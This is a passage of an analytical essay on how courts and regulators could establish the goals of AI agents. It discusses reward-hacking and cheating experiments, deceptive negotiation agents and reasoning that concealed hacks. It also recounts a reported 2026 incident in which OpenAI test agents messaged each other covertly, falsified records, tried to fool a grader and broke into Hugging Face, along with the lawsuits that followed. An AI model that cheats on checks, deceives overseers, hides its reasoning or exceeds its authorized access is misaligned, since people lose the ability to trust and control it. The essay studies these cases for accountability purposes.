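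Public authorities have started to use such tools. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack off-limits computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked off-limits systems more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

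The comparison with earlier models may be the most useful part in court, because an odd feature of the simulation would probably affect all three models. AISI sensibly switched off the filters that normally block such activity, because it wanted to measure the model's own propensity. But a claimant harmed by the released product would also have to show that the filters failed to stop the attack, which a simulation without filters cannot establish.

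Asking a model what it did is much easier, but the answers are unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI also tested five leading models in cybersecurity exercises, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when AISI questioned them. A denial from the cancellation chatbot would therefore be very weak evidence. An admission would be somewhat stronger evidence, but language models tend to agree with the person questioning them, so an expert should ask neutral questions and check how often a model that has done nothing wrong also confesses.

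### Is persistence evidence of intention?

Gervais and Nay count persistence towards a goal as a reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. To test AI agents for it, they told an agent to build a small server program with a login system, and made things go wrong while it worked. Software components were missing, the agent lacked permission to use certain files, another program occupied the connection it needed, and its settings became corrupted. The order and severity of these failures varied at random over 50 trials.

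When a command failed, the agent usually tried another approach and hardly ever just repeated the command. In some trials it changed to another programming language. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task, so Gervais and Nay report a "goal drift rate" of zero. They think courts would normally regard such conduct as evidence of purpose.

Courts reason like this about people. A burglar who finds the door locked and climbs in through a window did not enter by accident. Chance is a similarly poor explanation for the agent's behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can pursue an assigned goal persistently and inventively. But Gervais and Nay had given the agent its goal, so they did not test whether an agent can have one that nobody assigned. An agent that merely followed instructions well would have got the same score.

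To test that, an investigator has to give the system an instruction that conflicts with the suspected goal. For example, the telecoms company's chatbot could be told to help customers leave as quickly as possible. If it then stops mentioning fees, it was probably responding to what its earlier instructions implied. If it keeps finding ways to deter customers, that is evidence of a goal that came from training, because obedience can't explain the behaviour.

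Fifty trials are also too few to rule out occasional goal abandonment. An agent that abandons its goal in 5.8% of trials would still have a 5% chance of never doing so in 50. The agent completed the task most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay attribute this to severe obstacles forcing it to rethink its whole approach. That is plausible, but the 50 trials were divided among several levels of severity, leaving few at each, so the pattern could be chance.

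Gervais and Nay observe that failed attempts can also be evidence of a goal, which would be useful in almost any investigation. In several trials that counted as failures, the agent had written a complete program that the damaged environment could not run. They compare this to an attempted crime, where a person can have a purpose without achieving it. An authority should likewise count the cancellation chatbot's false statements to customers who left anyway. Those conversations earned no reward and caused little loss, but they are equally good evidence of what the chatbot tends to do.

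#### The negotiation

The second experiment comes closer to an unintended goal. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a script. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically after fewer than half the permitted exchanges.

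The agents regularly misrepresented their positions without being told to. They made extreme opening offers and invented budget limits and cost constraints. Gervais and Nay conclude that such deception is a predictable by-product of giving an agent a broad mandate to get a good result. *IA caloteira* (Magalhães, 2026) reported a commercial parallel that October, in which Google's Gemini 4 refused refunds and lied to make a profit.

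A court would need to distinguish between these tactics. An extreme opening offer is ordinary bargaining, whereas "our budget is capped at $50,000" is a false statement of fact if there is no cap. Gervais and Nay do not give separate rates for the two. What the buyer's agent knew also matters. If its instructions did not mention a budget, it made up a figure but did not contradict anything it had been told. An expert could repeat the negotiation with the true budget in the instructions and vary only whether the agent has a reason to understate it. If the agent states false limits mainly when they help, it is using them to get a better price.

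Even then, the deception would be a means to the goal the researchers assigned. This would still be damaging for the telecoms company, because it suggests that an agent can resort to deception when a company asks it only for results. Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, companies that deploy agents without safeguards in sensitive areas will find it harder to deny that they knew the risk, and that courts may increasingly treat them as reckless rather than negligent.

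A published experiment does not prove that the manager in charge of customer retention had heard of it, so it is better evidence of negligence than of recklessness. The argument for recklessness would be much stronger if the company's own engineers had repeated the experiment and reported the result.

The company's lawyers would also ask how the experiments were run. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, designed, ran and first evaluated both experiments "with minimal human steering", and the description of them does not name the model that served as the agent. A witness who couldn't explain how the program classified a trial as involving no change of goal would struggle under cross-examination.

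### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the cancellation chatbot did this, an investigator might find the line "Customer is leaving and has no exit fee; mention one anyway." That line might not be reliable evidence of the chatbot's objective, even though it looks like a confession.

Training can make such evidence less reliable, as an accident at Google illustrates. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

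| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Terms related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An investigator who counted suspicious words would have concluded that reward hacking had more than halved, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. If there were 100 reward hacks at the start and 126 at the end, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

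Written reasoning still has some value, because even at the end of the run the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its reward hacks. A line in the chatbot's reasoning about inventing a fee would be a good reason to investigate further, but its absence would be weak evidence that the chatbot was honest, and weaker still if training had penalised what it wrote. An authority should ask the provider whether any part of the training reward depended on the reasoning, directly or by mistake.

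Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because no test for it existed yet. Even a careful expert who relied on that model's reasoning at the time could have been wrong.

The best way to check a stated reason is to remove the circumstance it cites. If the chatbot writes that it mentions a fee because the customer is about to leave, an expert can repeat the earlier comparison with customers who have just renewed. A change in the reply would support the stated reason, and the expert could then present the experiment as the main evidence and the written reasoning as an illustration.

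Stored reasoning may be more useful as evidence against the company than against the chatbot. Suppose the logs contain hundreds of lines about nonexistent fees, and an engineer reviews them every week. It hardly matters whether those lines describe the true cause of the chatbot's replies, because the engineer learned from them that customers were getting false information.

### The same model in a different setting

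*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that an AI agent's surroundings can greatly affect its behavior, whereas the audits and tests above mostly treat a goal as something a model has in every setting. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and recorded the design and predictions for each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, but could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule.

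Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced these results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, having earlier seen an accepted cheat | 70% |
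| On a new problem, having earlier seen an empty record | 32% |

The model's parameters and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Even a single sentence could matter. When agents working alone read that the system accepts any work that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that had an empty record and did not see this sentence, 4 of 68 did. (This comparison also changed whether the agent was part of a team, so the sentence may not explain all of the difference.)

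The agents could have had the same goal throughout, such as getting their work accepted, while the record changed what they treated as allowed or possible. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both acts as a form of permission and supplies a method the agent might not have found. Copying fell from 96% to 68% after one line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The method was still there to copy, so the drop is evidence that permission mattered. The remaining copying is evidence that the method mattered too.

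Agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote in their reasoning that they did so because it had been accepted. Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes. In a smaller open model, Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent that had been told it may cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35. The margins of error overlap considerably, so a court should not rely much on that difference.

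The effect did not last long outside the conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread between neighbours and rose from 11% to 30% within a few rounds, but every agent followed the rule on the second problem. This suggests that the behaviour came largely from what the agents could see. If so, an enforcer would have to look at the company that built the shared record as well as the company that trained the model.

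This method provides close to the best evidence an expert could offer about causes. Vaid often changed one thing at a time, used large groups, and had the results checked by readers who did not know which group an agent came from. But the readers were language models, and in the first experiment more than a fifth of the submissions flagged by an automatic detector were not cheating, though Vaid then improved the detector. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results would therefore help to prove that a risk was foreseeable, but an authority would have to repeat the experiment on a company's own system to prove anything about that system.

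#### What a cheating rate is worth

Cheating also varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. In early December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results.

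| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

These figures could help show that a company chose a risky model when safer ones were available. They are less useful for proving what that model did in the company's product. The gap between the best and worst models in the table is 62 percentage points, while a change of setting moved a single model's rate by 87 points in Vaid's experiments. The tasks were different, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat a cheating rate as a fixed property of a model.

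An average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A model that cheats in about 4% of runs might do so occasionally in every scenario, or every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. The second pattern would look much more like a goal that depends on circumstances, so an expert should ask for the results of each scenario, particularly those that resemble the defendant's product. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark on dark patterns, which are techniques that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on it. For a chatbot that talks to customers, this benchmark is probably more relevant than the one on cheating.

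The figures also depend on how cheating is defined. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. That is clearly bad behaviour, but it might be carelessness. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a defendant would be entitled to object to evidence it could not examine. A court might have to order disclosure under conditions that keep the items out of future training data.

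Different audits can reach very different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier checks on a cybersecurity benchmark that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Its own audit of 22 models on 23 tasks found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The models and methods differed, so the earlier figures were not necessarily wrong, but a judge who heard only one figure could easily get the wrong impression. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and instead builds in opportunities to cheat, like those in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count more dependable, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that the designers built in.

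Kouremetis also tested whether warnings reduce cheating. With the strictest warning, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often with a warning than without one. Neither the telecoms company nor an authority could therefore assume what effect the company's instruction to be accurate had on the number of false statements. Either could find out by running the same conversations with and without the instruction.

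An authority should test the chatbot's surroundings in the same way. Suppose the company automatically marks a conversation as "successful" whenever the customer stays, and shows the chatbot a selection of these conversations as examples. A false fee in one of them could then spread to other conversations without further training, much as an accepted cheat spread among Vaid's agents. To check for this, the authority should test a copy of the chatbot with the instructions, examples and shared records it had when customers complained, then test it again without the examples. If the false fees disappear, the evidence points to the system that marked the conversations, and the authority should question whoever set it up.

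## Real incidents and the enforcement that followed

Vaid's agents cheated in experiments that Vaid had designed to tempt them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cheated on a test in a way nobody had planned, and broke into another company's computers in the process. Outside researchers then studied the agents' messages and written reasoning to find out why. California sued OpenAI in November, but its main argument does not depend on why the agents cheated.

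### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other route would fail. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that nobody can break into about 30–40% of the targets that way, so an agent given one of those targets could pass only by cheating.

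OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed from it that a grader would check their records and reject any flag they had not earned. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to deceive this grader. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents eventually joined an attack on the platform. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

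The agents were trying to beat a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up a grader to read their records, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator who looked only at OpenAI's real scoring rules would have found the attack pointless, because it makes sense only in light of how the agents thought the scoring worked. This is a good reason for definitions of intention, like Ashton's, to refer to the system's own estimate of what its actions could achieve.

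### How METR reached its finding on motive

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing answers. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

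Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. To study motive, these analysis agents examined the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tagged every reason for joining they could detect.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
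| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive: around 60% wanted to understand or get access to the scorer, and roughly 30% wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's record to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face thought the intruders wanted answers to a cybersecurity test. The 60% figure is therefore only a rough guide, and it describes agents that joined at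 the peak, not those that started the attack.

The agents' earlier conduct is better evidence of their goal. Before the attack, they had tried to replace target programs with easier ones, tamper with their own records and interfere with the grading process. All three would have helped them fool the grader, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. Trying different methods to get the same result is good evidence of a goal. Many agents were also confident by then that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

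A defence lawyer could still challenge the finding on several grounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal research model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified their records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while really running another. The cases researchers found were all small tests, but more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to spot. Before relying on the finding in court, an authority should have people, or at least a different model, recheck a random sample of the transcripts.

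It is also unclear whose success the agents were pursuing. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not normally do. But many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may have treated one another's messages as instructions. The records are good evidence that the agents were trying to fool the grader, but weaker evidence that they generally wanted to help one another.

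The best approach would have been to tell an agent how OpenAI really scores the test, or guarantee it a pass, and see whether it still joined the attack. METR could not do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The behavior of one important coordinating agent is a rough substitute. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. If OpenAI still has the model, an authority could ask for the experiment to be run in a simulated network.

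The investigation also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions a fuller inquiry should address, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its causes. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

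### What California has to prove

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. The table sets out what California courts generally require.

| Claim | What the state must prove | Does it need the agents' goal? |
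|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | That the practice broke some other law | Only if that other law does |
| Unfair practice | On one common test, that the harm outweighs the practice's usefulness | No |
| Fraudulent practice | That OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | No |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that many people share, which OpenAI caused or helped to cause | No |

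The California Attorney General says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but did not follow its own policies. Under this law, a "fraudulent" practice does not require intent to deceive, so California can win this claim by showing that OpenAI did not do what it promised.

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". That phrase treats the agents' acts as the company's own, but the case does not need to use those acts to attribute any intention to OpenAI, because the business practice in question is how OpenAI runs its tests, which people at the company decided.

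The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This can be consistent with the attack being foreseeable, because a company can foresee that an agent with hacking skills will break some rule when given an impossible task, without foreseeing that hundreds of agents will organise themselves on a message board. OpenAI's best argument is probably that the state must show the company could have foreseen something close to what happened. California would want the court to ask only whether OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of escape.

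Some of the best evidence on this point is in METR's timeline, although METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards:

- On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the system for installing software. They were already using it to leave one another messages.
- On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day.
- On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages.
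- On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments. Agents were leaving one another messages again by the following day.

According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That may be true of the attack, but by early July the company was investigating how its agents had gained access they should not have had. A court would want to know what the people who approved the restart had read. If they had seen the agents' messages to one another, it would be hard to call the new message board a surprise. If the investigators had found only a technical fault, OpenAI would be in a much better position.

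The California Attorney General also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments. Taken alone, that decision is easier to defend than relying on containment that had already failed once, because developers have to switch off the filters that block hacking to measure how well a model can hack. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra, though only in a simulation.

The nuisance claim may be the hardest to win, because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the attack hit one company and was over by 13 July. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger to anyone with a connected computer, and cites later incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases that store health information.

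### OpenAI's response

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organisations.

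OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out has some force. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by private groups under the same statute, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants and describes incidents involving Anthropic's models as well. But the objection could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab knows its agents sometimes behave this way, OpenAI can hardly say it had no reason to expect it. The changes OpenAI has made since July are better evidence of good faith and might persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary.

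### Where the agents' goals could still matter

The agents' state of mind could become relevant if California relied on a hacking law to show an unlawful practice. The state's computer crime statute, for example, punishes a person who knowingly accesses a system without permission. In the transcripts, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Such statements from a human employee would be strong evidence against the employee and perhaps the company, but since agents wrote them, the state would still need to show that a human at OpenAI had the required knowledge.

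Motive could also matter under California's incident-reporting law, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. METR found that when agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, the reason was always to trick the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could cite this finding to argue that the tampering was ordinary cheating. But the agents also often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's own.

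The agents' goals matter most to the remedy. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and the right changes depend on why the agents attacked. If they were trying to beat an imagined grader, OpenAI could remove impossible tasks and tell agents exactly how it scores them. If training had made them too ready to help one another, clearer scoring would help much less, and OpenAI might have to change how it trains agents to collaborate. Better isolation would help in either case, and a judge can order it without deciding why the agents attacked. But isolation alone would leave the tendency in place, and agents could attack again if they found another way out.

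### The suits over ChatGPT

Other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells its users, starting with Florida on 1 June. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's complaint has ten counts under several legal theories, which require different things of the company.

| Florida's theory | State of mind the company must usually have had |
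|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | None for a breach. For penalties, it knew or should have known that the practice was deceptive or unfair |
| Negligence | None, but it failed to take reasonable care |
| Strict liability | None |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | It knew that a statement was false and meant people to rely on it |
| Public nuisance | Usually none |

Only the fraud theory requires proof of dishonesty. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. If the state can prove who received those warnings and when, the warnings would support nearly every theory in the table. The dates are even more important because the Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

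By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, Boone reports. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. In Boone's summary, the states contend that the chatbots are "pretending to be agreeable and compassionate" while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

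The states would be unwise to make their case depend on the word "pretending". To prove that a chatbot was faking compassion, they would have to show what it was trying to do, and OpenAI could answer that the chatbot had merely learned a friendly style from human text. It would be enough to prove that the style led people to trust bad advice, that OpenAI knew or should have known this, and that the company told the public otherwise.

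### A different difficulty in Europe

If the EU's AI Office investigated the Hugging Face attack, it would first have to consider which model was responsible. An internal OpenAI model ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said this model was not intended for production, and the AI Act's duties mostly concern models that a provider has put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, so the office would have a firmer basis for asking whether OpenAI had properly assessed that model's propensities. The attack ended about three weeks before the European Commission could enforce the Act's duties on such models.

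Public statements do not always distinguish carefully between released and internal models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. If that meant a public release, it would conflict with what OpenAI told METR about its internal model. Such an error could decide a case under a law that applies only to products on the market, though it would hardly matter to a nuisance claim.

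### Getting hold of the records

Enforcers have mostly asked for evidence about the company. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He complains that the company answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. METR, whose researchers OpenAI had invited, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts despite having no legal powers. If California's account is right, OpenAI gave METR far more than it gave the attorney general. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with him.

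OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate and could redact any non-public information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it. But it acknowledges that in some drafting and redaction decisions, it considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders. This compromise is understandable for an organisation that depends on cooperation, but an authority should get the underlying records and not rely on the published report alone.

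Interpreting California's most memorable figure also requires those records. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and, according to the complaint, had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua). The figures do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. An agent that opened a forbidden web page for a few seconds and a swarm that took over a company's servers might each count as one incident. An undisclosed incident would also not necessarily make OpenAI's public statements misleading, since that depends on what the company had promised to disclose.

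The number of incidents may not determine the size of the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost them $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. If they count that way here, the claim about OpenAI's safety promises could cost the company far more than the attack.

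These are still allegations. The complaint is based on "information and belief", and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate or its statements misleading. To decide, a judge would need a dated list of the incidents that shows what each agent did, who at OpenAI found out, and whether the experiments continued afterwards.
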